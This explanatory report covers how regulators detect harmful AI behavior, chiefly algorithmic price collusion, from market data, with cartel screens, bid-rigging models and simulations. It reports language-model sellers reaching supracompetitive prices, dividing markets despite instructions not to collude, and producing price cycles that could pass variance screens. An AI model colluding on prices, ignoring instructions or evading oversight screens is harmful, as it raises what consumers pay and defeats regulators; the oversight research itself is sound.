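# Detecting Harmful AI Behavior from Market-Level Outcome Data

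## What it means to oversee AI through market outcomes

Market-level outcome data show what happened in a market, such as prices, bids, trades, accidents or complaints, but not the inner workings of the systems that produced those outcomes. Companies now use AI systems to set prices, trade securities, drive cars and answer customers, and the regulators responsible for those activities often have little besides these data. The question of how much harm regulators can find this way predates AI. Economists have spent decades working out how to recognize a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree on prices, from prices alone.

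Germany's fuel stations are a well-studied case. Since August 2013, they have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the national competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. It trains on past prices, sales and costs, keeps learning from new ones and, by its developers' account, mostly runs without human intervention. Suppose both stations in a two-station postcode adopt it. Their margins, meaning the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost, stay the same for about a year and then start to climb. The authority can follow every price change, but it cannot see the software, and nobody has told it that the stations use any.

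Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used national price records and found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the increase at almost 40% relative to markets where no station adopted. The estimate has changed between versions of the study. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave 38% for two-station markets, while the OECD's background note *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) quotes 28%. The draft also reports the year's delay, and no change where only one of two stations adopted.

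The obvious suspicion is collusion, in which sellers keep prices high either by agreement (explicit collusion) or by reacting to one another without an agreement (tacit collusion). Tacit collusion depends on retaliation. A station that undercuts its rival gains customers, but if the rival matches the cut within minutes, the gain disappears and both stations earn less than before, so neither has much reason to cut. Software that monitors rivals' prices all day makes retaliation faster. In the German data, a station in a market where both stations had adopted the software became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

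Judging whether a price is too high requires a competitive benchmark, which is an estimate of the price or profit that would arise without collusion. A price above the benchmark is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Researchers who simulate a market can calculate the benchmark exactly because they wrote the demand and cost equations. An auditor of a real market probably cannot, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) note in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. The German study instead compared markets with the software to similar markets without it.

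Fuel prices are unusually good data because the law requires stations to report them. Competition authorities that screen for cartels work mostly with public procurement records, which can have large gaps. The Catalan authority had trouble obtaining the losing bids as well as the winning one, according to the OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022). Financial supervisors hold trading records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, looks for insider trading by reviewing how much was traded before major announcements. Safety regulators collect reports of crashes and injuries, and AI oversight bodies can collect incident reports and complaints. Coverage differs greatly across these sources, since an exchange logs every trade automatically but harm from a chatbot is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it.

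### Why the systems themselves are often out of reach

An authority that could read the pricing software would not need to infer so much from prices, but confidentiality is the usual obstacle. Clark and Ershov found that developers of pricing software disclose little about their algorithms, and firms seldom announce that they have bought such software. Eschenbaum and Meylahn treat the authority's level of access as a choice for the legislature, since more access improves the chances of finding collusion but weakens the protection of firms' data, algorithms and business practices.

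An authority may also lack the legal power to obtain a pricing model. In April 2026 a German court blocked the Bundeskartellamt's requests for information from Argus Media and S&P Global, two agencies that publish fuel price assessments. The authority halted its investigation of the wholesale market and appealed, as MLex reported in *German watchdog stalls fuel investigation after court ruling* (2026). The requests did not concern AI, but a company could bring the same kind of challenge against a demand for its pricing model. If a seller only rents its software from a company abroad, it has no code to hand over, and the authority may be unable to compel the foreign company to provide it.

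The authority must also make sense of whatever it obtains. Clark and Ershov are fairly hopeful that it can. They argue that human colluders keep their pricing rules in their heads, while an algorithm's rules are in its code, so an authority could identify the dangerous ones and insist that firms avoid them. Eschenbaum and Meylahn doubt that this is practical, since source code and training data may be too difficult to obtain and interpret. The difficulty depends largely on the type of software. If a programmer wrote the rule "match any price cut within five minutes", an inspector can find it. In a system that learned to price from experience, the code describes how the system learns, and its response to a rival's price cut is encoded in numbers that training produced.

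*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) contrasts two approaches to oversight. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that authorities examine an algorithm's code and also test its output in live use. Hartline and colleagues later proposed a statistical test of the output. The Competition Law Association's *When Codes Collude* (2026) reports that an official of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suggested at a June 2026 panel that the agency's practical ability to look inside an algorithm may be improving.

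Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that a price history records one path through a learned pricing policy and does not show how the policy would have responded in situations that never came up. If neither of the two German stations ever tries a price cut, the authority never observes the retaliation that may be keeping prices up. Running test prices through a copy of the software would help the authority check for such retaliation.

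### How an outcome screen works

An outcome screen is a statistical rule that flags a market, firm or product for investigation when a statistic computed from its outcome data crosses a threshold. Whoever runs the screen chooses the statistic, sets the threshold and investigates the flagged cases.

The choice of statistic depends on how the harm is expected to affect the market. If collusion raises profits, the retail margin is a natural candidate for fuel, and an analyst can compute it from outside the firm. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) does this by subtracting the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading area from the pump price without taxes and fees. If a cartel instead holds prices steady, the effect might show up in the variance of prices sooner than in their level.

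The threshold is a judgment, and results can depend on it heavily. In the German study, researchers had to infer from price records which stations had adopted the software. Their procedure works like a screen, although it flags software use rather than harm. For each station, they found the week with the sharpest break in each of several pricing habits, such as the number of price changes per day and the speed of response to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of those breaks fell within four weeks of each other. The 2021 draft used three habits and identified about 30% of stations as adopters. The version that Clark and Ershov describe used four, only partly the same, and identified about 20%. Most of the breaks fell in 2017, around the time the software came on the market, which supports the method in general. But the number of supposed adopters can change by about a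 third depending on the researchers' choices.

A flag is a positive result from a screen, and it is a reason to investigate, not a finding of harm. *Behavioral Screening and the Detection of Cartels* (Harrington, 2006) says that an industry picked up by a screen warrants closer investigation, not prosecution. The OECD reports that authorities mostly use screens to open cases or to decide which ones to pursue first, and that a screen rarely supplies enough proof by itself.

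Investigators need that last step because the statistic can cross the threshold for reasons unrelated to the harm. Since April 1, 2026, a German rule meant to protect drivers has allowed fuel stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* estimates that the rule increased average gasoline margins by 5 to 6 cents per liter. The 2021 draft of the adoption study estimated the software's effect in two-station markets at 3.2 cents. A margin screen sensitive enough to catch the software would therefore probably have flagged stations across the country that April, even though the rule caused the increase.

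Such a flag is a false positive, meaning that the screen has flagged a market or firm where the harm is absent. A false negative is a real harm that the screen does not flag. Power is the probability that a test flags a harm of a given size when it is present, so a screen with high power produces few false negatives for harms of that size. To judge how far to trust a flag, an authority also needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases in which the harm is present. The predictive value depends on the base rate, the share of all screened cases in which the harm is present. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) illustrates the effect of a low base rate. A market in which two firms sell an identical product and demand is steady is ideal for a cartel, and a screen for risky market structures would surely flag it. Harrington nonetheless expects most such markets to contain no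 cartel, because cartels are rare overall.

In 2006, Korea's competition authority introduced a screen for bid rigging, in which bidders for a contract decide in advance who will win. The screen scored public tenders on signs such as few bidders and large gaps between winning and losing bids. So many tenders scored high that, according to the OECD, the authority had difficulty choosing which to investigate, and it later reworked the screen.

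Regulators might apply three kinds of methods to AI. Price screens search for collusive markers, which are patterns in prices or bids that are more likely under collusion than under competition. They require some prior idea of what collusion looks like, so they miss forms of it that nobody has yet described. Anomaly detection doesn't require this. The analyst establishes a baseline of normal behavior and flags departures from it, as credit card companies do to find fraud. *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (Harrington and Imhof, 2022) defines an anomaly as a pattern that is inexplicable or inconsistent with competition. But if every seller was already using the same harmful software when the analyst set the baseline, the harm will look normal. Incident counting applies where the harm leaves discrete events, such as crashes or complaints. The analyst divides the number of incidents by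 exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred, and both numbers can be wrong.

### Four things "detect" can mean

A regulator who claims to have detected harmful AI behavior may have flagged a market as unusual, shown that the outcome has no innocent explanation, traced it to a particular AI system, or proved a breach of law. These claims require very different amounts of evidence. In his work on human cartels, Harrington separates screening, verification (the attempt to exclude competition as the explanation) and prosecution. When software sets the prices, tracing should be a separate step, because the cause could be the vendor's model, the settings a seller chose, or a manager who overrode both.

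The German study clearly produced a flag, because margins in fully adopting markets diverged from those in comparable markets, and any authority with the same records could have noticed the divergence.

It also gave some evidence against innocent explanations. If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand better or following wholesale costs more closely, stations with no competitor in their postcode should have gained too, but the 2021 draft found no significant change in average margins at those stations. The year's delay and the quick matching of price cuts fit the idea that the algorithms learned to collude tacitly, but do not quite prove it. The OECD lists another possibility, that the algorithms failed to learn to compete effectively, and cites work showing that prices can rise without collusion when sellers know that rivals will instantly match any cut. Drivers pay more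 in all of these cases, but the difference matters to a regulator choosing a remedy.

The researchers could not trace the outcome to its source from price records alone. They inferred adoption rather than observing it, and they could not tell whether neighboring stations had bought the same product or competing ones. This matters because a vendor whose system serves both stations and pools their data may be coordinating its own customers, while stations with separate systems have no such coordinator. To find out which products stations use, Clark and Ershov recommend collecting data beyond prices through a census of fuel-pricing software.

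The study reports no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any software firm or fuel brand. Even a complete account of what the algorithms did might not establish a breach of law, because most jurisdictions prohibit agreements between competitors, and sellers whose systems merely react to each other have made none. In 2023 the OECD's staff knew of no case anywhere against tacit collusion by autonomous algorithms. Enforcers have since become more active. *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* (Slaughter and May, 2026) describes the UK authority as actively screening for algorithmic collusion and reports several algorithmic pricing investigations at the European Commission.

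Legislators can change how much work it takes to get from one of these four achievements to the next. Under a new provision of German competition law, the Bundeskartellamt can start from a conspicuous gap between prices and costs, which the companies must then justify, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Fuel prices and competition law*. The noon rule goes further because it defines the breach as an outcome. A price increase at 4 p.m. violates the rule regardless of the motive or which system set the price, so an authority doesn't have to rule out innocent explanations or trace the increase to a particular system.

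Even so, the data are open to dispute. The consumer service Mehr-Tanken found price increases at forbidden times at 2,995 of 15,240 stations in the first six weeks, excluding the hour around noon to allow for reporting errors. DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports that station operators blamed slow transmission from tills and pumps. The Bundeskartellamt uses the same price data to monitor compliance automatically, but the data are much weaker evidence of collusion. Its spokesperson said in osna.fm's *German Antitrust Authority Investigates Loopholes in New Gas Price Hike Rules* that a price increase alone does not violate antitrust law, and that it matters whether the oil market can explain the increase.

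## How price and bid screens find human cartels

Prices can be high for innocent reasons, so cartel investigators use two kinds of screens. A structural screen flags markets where collusion is likely, based on features such as few sellers, identical products, steady demand and barriers to new firms. A behavioral screen flags conduct that resembles collusion, such as prices that barely move when costs change.

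Structural screens flag too many markets, since most markets that would suit a cartel do not have one. Harrington and Imhof attribute these false positives to missing variables. Economists cannot yet explain why firms conspire in one market and compete in a very similar one, and they lack data on many factors that might matter.

Structural screens are also poor at showing when a cartel is active. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, road builders rigged nearly every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) rates that market on eleven structural traits and finds that nine favored collusion, including high entry barriers and frequent contact between firms. Most of these traits would have been much the same a year after the cartel collapsed, but the bids changed. During the cartel, the lowest bids were close to engineers' cost estimates or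 above them, and afterward they were roughly 30 percentage points below. A structural screen that relied mainly on the number of firms might have missed Ticino, because seventeen road builders were active there.

Structural screens can still help an authority decide where to run behavioral ones, which do most of the work in practice.

### Markers, breaks and anomalies

The most obvious collusive marker is a price well above that of the same product in similar markets. Another is an unusually stable price. A competitive seller changes its price whenever a shift in cost or demand makes that profitable, but cartel members have to agree on a change first, and may leave the price alone to avoid a dispute. While a cartel controlled urethane, a chemical product, its price stayed very steady even though the cost of the main input swung widely. The price of citric acid followed a V shape, falling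 sharply before the firms began to collude, which may be why they did so, and then rising gradually under the cartel.

A structural break is an abrupt change in how prices behave. It can be a sign that a cartel has formed, collapsed or temporarily broken down. The researchers who studied German fuel stations used this idea when they looked for the week in which a station's pricing changed. Mexico's largest public health provider bought generic drugs by auction, and for a time the prices it paid for insulin and calcium were high and hardly varied from one tender to the next. Then they suddenly dropped and became erratic. Harrington and Imhof think a simple plot of those prices would have justified an investigation.

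They also argue that the end of a cartel is easier to spot than the beginning, because members can phase in a price increase but cannot control a collapse. This is a drawback for a regulator that wants to prevent harm, since buyers have already overpaid by then.

Breakdowns in collusion can be just as visible. In 139 Japanese road-paving tenders, the local government set a maximum and a minimum bid. The winning bid was between 91% and 95% of the maximum in 123 tenders and exactly at the minimum in the other 16. The likely explanation is that the firms usually colluded, but bid the minimum when they could not agree or when an outsider took part.

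Anomalies, patterns that competition cannot explain, can be simple. In 1994, researchers reported that Nasdaq dealers, who then quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, were avoiding odd eighths. If nobody uses odd eighths, the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices cannot be smaller than a quarter of a dollar. Investigators later found that the habit was a way to keep dealers' margins high.

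In Ohio, some dairies bid less to supply milk to school districts farther from their plants, even though delivery there cost more. They were colluding in nearby districts and competing with outsiders farther away. Economists have also found sets of auctions in which the winning bid was almost never close to the next-best bid, which is odd if every bidder is trying to win at the highest price it can.

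### Two screening statistics worked through

Collusion tends to raise prices and steady them, and both effects lower the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Harrington and Imhof illustrate this with a cartel that sold frozen perch, using figures from a 2006 study by Abrantes-Metz and colleagues. In the cartel years, the price had a mean of 3.544 and a standard deviation of 0.078, so the coefficient was 0.078 / 3.544 = 0.022. Afterward, the mean was 2.970 and the standard deviation was 0.283, so the coefficient was 0.095, more than four times as high.

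The price's coefficient of variation was 77% lower in the cartel years, mostly because the standard deviation was 72% lower. The mean was only 19% higher, so a screen based on the price level alone would have had a much weaker signal. Costs were also somewhat steadier in the cartel years, which could innocently explain some of the drop, but their coefficient of variation was only 29% lower (0.158 during the cartel and 0.221 afterward).

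In an auction, an analyst can calculate the same coefficient across the bids in a single tender. Auctions also offer statistics that ordinary prices do not. When a cartel has chosen the winner of a contract, the other members often submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high to win and make the tender look competitive. Cover bids have to be safely above the chosen winner's bid, but there is no need for them to differ much from each other. The relative distance measures this pattern:

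relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

In one rigged Swiss tender with six bids, the lowest bid was 36,800 francs below the next one, while neighboring losing bids were 3,561 to 6,141 francs apart. The standard deviation of the five losing bids is about 7,400 francs, so the relative distance is 36,800 / 7,400, or 4.97.

One such tender is weak evidence of a cartel. Huber and Imhof (2019) calculated the statistic for several hundred Swiss tenders in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*. It averaged 2.69 when cartels were active and 0.83 when firms were competing, but it reached 8.07 in one competitive tender. A high value is stronger evidence if it recurs and the same firms take turns winning.

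The denominator is essential because the plain percentage gap between the two lowest bids averaged 3.9% in the rigged tenders and 4.9% in the competitive ones. Used alone, that gap would have made the competitive tenders look slightly more suspicious than the rigged ones.

### Training a model on past cartels

The Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO) originally judged such statistics by eye, using values from its past investigations as benchmarks. A machine learning algorithm instead learns from past cases how to combine the statistics. Huber and Imhof used 584 construction tenders involving four Swiss cartels. They labeled 299 tenders as collusive because a cartel was active at the time, and 285 as competitive because the cartel had collapsed or the authority had opened an investigation.

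For each tender, they calculated ten inputs, including the coefficient of variation, the relative distance and the number of bidders. They trained the algorithm on the inputs and labels of a random three-quarters of the tenders to find which combinations of inputs went with collusion. For the remaining quarter, the algorithm used only the inputs to estimate the probability that each tender was collusive, and flagged those with a probability of at least 0.5. The researchers compared the flags with the true labels, repeated the procedure 100 times with new random splits, and averaged the results.

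Both methods classified 84% of tenders correctly. One wrongly flagged 18% of the competitive tenders and missed 14% of the collusive ones, while the other wrongly flagged 15% and missed 17%. An authority worried about false positives can raise the threshold for flagging a tender, but it will then miss many more collusive ones. At a threshold of 0.7, false positives fell to about 10% and false negatives rose to about 30%.

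Huber and Imhof obtained the 84% on data they call a "near-ideal setting". About half of the tenders were collusive, which is probably a much higher share than an authority would see in routine screening. The random split also put tenders from the same four cartels in both the training and test data. The 84% therefore measures how well the method recognizes further tenders by cartels it was trained on, which is easier than finding a new cartel.

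The cartels in the sample were also complete, meaning every bidder belonged to them. A single outsider bidding competitively can spread the bids out and hide the pattern. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) deals with this by calculating the markers for every possible group of three or four bidders in a tender, then using their minimum, maximum, mean and median across the groups as inputs. Six bidders can form 20 different groups of three. If one of the six is an outsider, ten of those groups contain only cartel members, and the bunching of their bids is still visible.

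The method was tested by adding simulated competitive bids to the Ticino tenders. With five such bids per tender, the ordinary markers misclassified 24% of tenders and the subgroup markers 14%. The subgroup markers helped less in two real Swiss cases that included bidders from outside the cartel, where they reduced errors by around a quarter.

After a screen flags a tender, an authority still has to work out which firms to investigate. In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) therefore classified groups of three firms, using every tender in which all three had bid. They classified about 90% of the groups correctly in Switzerland and Italy and 94% in Japan.

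### Moving a screen to a new market

An authority mostly needs screens for markets where nobody has yet proved a cartel, so a model has to work on data unlike its training data. Imhof and Wallimann's results show why this is difficult. The table gives the typical coefficient of variation (in percent) for the groups of firms they studied.

| Country | Competing groups | Colluding groups | Competing ÷ colluding |
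|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3.19 | 1.06 | 3.0 |
| Switzerland | 6.80 | 3.38 | 2.0 |
| Italy | 30.73 | 10.13 | 3.0 |

Collusion lowered the coefficient in all three countries. But the coefficient was slightly lower for competing firms in Japan than for colluding firms in Switzerland, so a threshold based on Swiss cartels could easily flag honest Japanese bidders.

Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), in *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, classified 88% to 97% of tenders correctly when they trained and tested their models on data from a cartel in Okinawa, Japan. When they trained on data from Japan and tested on data from Switzerland, or the reverse, one type of model classified 57% to 62% correctly and another 82% to 87%, according to Harrington and Imhof. Subtracting each screen's national average from its values improved the results. This correction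 requires no labeled cases from the new country, but it could make detection worse if cartels are so common there that the average reflects collusion.

*Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, covering 73 cartels in seven European countries between 2004 and 2021. Its models were 70% to 84% accurate across different cartels and countries. Accuracy was 97% when the models were trained and tested on a single cartel, as in most earlier studies. Much of those studies' success thus seems to come from testing models on the cartels they were trained on.

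Recent models also use the connections between bids. In *Collusion Detection with Graph Neural Networks*, Gomes, Kueck and colleagues (2024) linked bids made in the same tender or by the same company, so that the model could consider related bids when assessing each one. It detected complex patterns of collusion better than ordinary neural networks.

Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, linked whole tenders instead. The strength of a link depends on how close together the tenders were in time and what share of their bidders they had in common. If two tenders each attracted five bidders and four firms bid in both, the overlap is four out of six different bidders. Each tender's classification draws on the tenders linked to it, so one unusual tender matters less.

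Each test left an entire market out of the training data. Across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, the model was right 91% of the time on average, compared with 76% for an older method that assessed each tender separately. With markets in Brazil, Finland and Sweden added, the figures were 84% and 74%. These are solid gains, although the 91% comes from the best of many settings, and the worst averaged 79%.

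Some of the errors would cause problems in practice. The model wrongly flagged 98 of 310 competitive tenders in Finland and 18 of 38 in one Swiss market. The Swiss errors probably arose because the same few firms kept bidding after the cartel ended and their new tenders were linked to the old, rigged ones.

All of these models need the amounts of the losing bids, which many authorities do not have. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) uses only the names of the bidders and the winner. It looks for pairs of firms in which one wins suspiciously often when the other also bids, assuming that every bidder in a tender has an equal chance of winning. If two firms meet in five tenders with four bidders each, the chance that a given one of them wins all five is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. An office ranks high for risk if many of its tenders involve such pairs.

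They applied this to 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines and found at least one suspicious pair in 407 of 564 markets, where a market is one district office during one three-year period. That is far too many to investigate, so the ranking matters more than the flags. Two of the three offices that had been referred to the competition authority for bid rigging were among the twelve ranked highest for 2023–2025. This is encouraging, but a referral doesn't prove collusion. The equal-chance assumption is also crude, since a firm with lower costs than its rivals will keep beating them even without a cartel.

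### When one screen misses what another finds

A model that Imhof, Viklund and Huber trained on construction tenders failed to distinguish collusive from competitive tenders in the Ohio milk case, flagging 22% of the collusive ones and 27% of the competitive ones. Most of these tenders had only three bids, too few to form a clear pattern. Cartel members may also have stayed out of each other's districts instead of submitting cover bids. An analyst with a map could still have noticed the anomaly described earlier, that dairies charged less for longer deliveries, but the model could not.

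Imhof, Madies and Huber found that tests comparing bids with costs often failed to detect the Ticino cartel. Economists often run these tests, estimating each firm's costs from its distance to the site and its backlog of work. If the firms are competing, their bids should be unrelated to each other after economists account for these costs, and every firm's bids should respond to costs in the same way. But the Ticino cartel had a written agreement that favored firms with little work on hand and, for smaller contracts, those closest to the site, so its bids followed costs much as competitive bids would. The researchers estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%.

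Comparing the bids with the engineers' estimates would not have helped either, because the engineers had come to treat cartel prices as normal. The cover bids were harder to disguise. In Huber and Imhof's sample, where about half of the collusive tenders came from Ticino, the bunching of losing bids was one of the clearest signs of collusion. An authority that relied on one type of test could have missed either cartel, which is a good reason to run several.

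### What authorities use and what they have caught

In a 2016 survey, 15 of 27 competition authorities said they did some screening. The OECD reports that interest has grown since then, partly because fewer cartel members are confessing in return for leniency. Leniency applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020.

The national summaries in the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) describe a range of screening systems. Denmark's Bid Viewer combines statistics for individual tenders, machine-learning models and analysis of how companies bid over time, and the Danish authority shares its code with other agencies. Singapore's authority runs a bid screen and then compares the text of rival firms' tender documents, since similarities can suggest that the firms prepared them together. In 2017 the UK's CMA released a tool that public buyers could run on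 their own tenders. The OECD found that scattered data limited the tool, and *'Screening for Cartels' in Public Procurement* (2019) criticized the CMA for publishing it.

The clearest confirmed success of a bid screen comes from Switzerland. The Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO) began developing a screen in 2008, using only data it could obtain without alerting the firms. In *Screening for Bid-rigging*, Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017) describe applying it to road construction tenders with no prior information about collusion. The screen picked out a group of firms whose bids suggested a local cartel that used cover bids and took turns winning. COMCO opened an investigation in the canton of St. Gallen in 2013 and imposed sanctions in 2016. It found every flagged firm guilty, although four appealed.

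In South Africa, a screen of the cement industry gave the competition authority grounds for a dawn raid. The raid prompted cartel members to apply for leniency, and convictions followed.

Brazil's competition authority says it opened an investigation in 2016 based solely on results from its screening system, Cérebro, which had identified 16 suspicious companies across 4,400 tenders. Police carried out searches in 2020, and by 2022 the authority had brought proceedings against 42 companies and 43 individuals.

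These cases show that screening can uncover a cartel that nobody has reported, but they do not give its success rate. Authorities seldom reveal how often they run screens or how many flags do not lead to a cartel, partly because they do not want to help cartels avoid detection. The cases also do not show how many cartels screening misses.

Conditions were also unusually favorable for screening, especially in Switzerland. Official records there list every bid and bidder in a tender, so COMCO could examine losing bids as well as winning ones. The same firms met repeatedly under similar auction rules, which gave patterns time to build up. COMCO had also already investigated other cartels, so it knew what rigged bids looked like and when the rigging in those cases had started and stopped.

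German fuel prices are just as easy to obtain, but pump prices have no losing bids to compare them with, and as of 2023 there were no known cases of tacit algorithmic collusion to learn from. When authorities have no labeled examples, Harrington and Imhof recommend going back to markers, structural breaks and anomalies.

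## What pricing algorithms leave in price data

Most known markers of collusion come from human cartels, whose members have to agree on prices and hide the agreement. Sellers that leave pricing to software may do neither, so the markers may not apply to them. Researchers have looked for the markers by running pricing algorithms in simulated markets.

### How Q-learning sellers reach high prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simulated sellers compete repeatedly using Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each seller keeps a table with a row for every combination of prices that the sellers might have charged in the previous period and a column for every price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the total profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After every period,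 the seller updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this period + δ × highest entry in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. The discount factor δ sets how much a future profit counts relative to a present one, so a seller with δ close to 1 is patient.

Sellers begin by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to whichever price has the highest entry. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) uses Calvano's settings, under which the chance of a random price falls from 67% after 100,000 periods to below 2% after a million. The sellers are not told to cooperate and cannot communicate.

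*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reuses Calvano's two-seller market, in which each unit costs 1 to supply. Competing sellers would charge 1.47 and earn 22.29 each per period, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 per period on each.

If both sellers charge 1.92, either can increase its profit for one period by about 7, to about 41, by cutting its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92, according to the market's demand formula. But if the rival retaliates and both earn the competitive profit in the next period, the first seller loses 11.46, so a single period of punishment is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

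Calvano's sellers settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, the other cut its price as well, and prices then gradually rose back to where they had been. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned punishment. They measured how far profits had risen with an index:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

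The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. If sellers in this market earn 30 on average, the index is (30 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.67. Outside a simulation, an authority has to estimate both benchmarks. If it overestimated the competitive profit at 26, the index would fall to 0.52.

Q-learning is too slow to explain much in real markets. Ye's sellers needed 2.3 million periods on average to settle on a strategy, which would take about 44 years at one price change every ten minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) attributes part of the delay to the random phase, because a seller cannot learn to collude with a rival that sets prices at random and so never punishes a price cut. More advanced algorithms in the same market sometimes learned to collude much faster. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no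 evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Calvano's experiment is therefore best read as proof that software can reach high prices without being told to collude, not as an estimate of how often it does.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models avoid the slow learning phase because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 periods. In each period, a model received its cost, the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes to itself. Its main instruction was to maximize long-run profit.

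The researchers tried two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. The other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually brings more sales, and the sellers charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6, for an index of 0.55. Prices were supracompetitive under both prompts, but the small change in wording made a large difference to profits.

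In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average profit was 27.19, so the index was 4.90 / 11.46 = 0.43. The average price was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The two measures differ because prices varied. If every seller had charged exactly 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. An authority that saw only the average price would therefore have overestimated how close these sellers came to monopoly profits.

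The way a firm deploys a model can matter as much as the model itself. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers and competition should push prices down to cost. Models that saw the raw history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high, but models that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 periods moved toward the competitive price. An authority therefore could not tell what prices to expect just from knowing which model a firm uses.

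Language models can also collude on something other than price. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had models choose how much of several products to sell. The models tended to divide the market by specializing in different products, and collusion was severe in 50% of runs. Instructing the models not to collude did not reliably reduce collusion, but a system of penalties triggered by public market outcomes cut severe collusion to 5.6% of runs. To detect this kind of collusion, an authority would need to know which products each seller sells.

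### Which cartel markers carry over

Some markers appear in algorithmic prices, but competing algorithms can produce them too. Ye's simulation shows this for price rigidity. Two Q-learning sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. Demand is randomly high or low each period, and both sellers know which before setting prices. The table compares the most common result for patient sellers (δ = 0.96) and less patient ones (δ = 0.76) with the two benchmarks.

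| | Price when demand is low | Price when demand is high | Share of monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Patient sellers | 2.66 | 2.66 | 81% |
| Less patient sellers | 2.11 | 1.05 | 40% |
| Monopoly | 3 | 5 | 100% |

In 49% of runs, patient sellers charged a single price regardless of demand. The coefficient of variation of those prices would be zero, so a variance screen would flag them. But the competitive price is constant too, because it equals the cost, which never changes. Very impatient sellers also tended to charge a constant price, close to the competitive one. A steady price is suspicious only if something should have changed it, as with the urethane cartel, whose input costs varied widely.

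Price rigidity also depends on what data the software stores. Ye's sellers stored the previous period's prices but not its demand. When they stored both, only about 2% of runs ended with a constant price, while 57% had higher prices when demand was high. A variance screen could therefore catch one version of a program and miss another that is just as harmful.

In 49% of runs with the less patient sellers, prices were lower when demand was high. A seller gains most from undercutting when there are many customers to win, so the sellers could not sustain a high price at those times. An economist might recognize this as a sign of collusion, but a screen that looked for high prices during busy periods would miss it. The pattern disappeared if only one seller could observe demand. The other seller then reacted to the informed seller's low prices as if they were an attempt to undercut, and the resulting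 price wars pushed prices down in all conditions.

Structural breaks are ambiguous for a different reason. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that many learning algorithms set prices at random at first and become more predictable over time. Prices would therefore become steadier as the software finished learning, whether it settled on a high price or a competitive one, so a screen could correctly detect the change without showing whether it was harmful.

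High prices can fluctuate. When Bichler and colleagues mixed two types of language-model sellers, one set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. The first would then briefly cut its price to win back customers before returning to the maximum. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost throughout. In price data, these cycles might look like vigorous competition, and the constant movement would help the sellers pass a variance screen.

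Pricing software does not always react quickly or strongly to a rival's price cut. German fuel stations with pricing algorithms did become quicker to match cuts, but the language models studied by Fish and colleagues reacted much more weakly. They estimated how a seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. A 10-cent cut by the rival predicted a cut of about 1 cent in the next period with the profit-focused prompt, and only 0.2 cents with the other prompt. Models that revise their plans every 25 periods cannot respond immediately.

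The models' written notes gave stronger evidence that the models set prices to avoid retaliation. When the researchers replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the seller charged 0.039 more on average. This helps explain the high prices, but an authority with only price data could not run the test.

### Other explanations for a high price

Several explanations can predict the same high prices, so the prices alone cannot show which one is right. Economists call this the identification problem.

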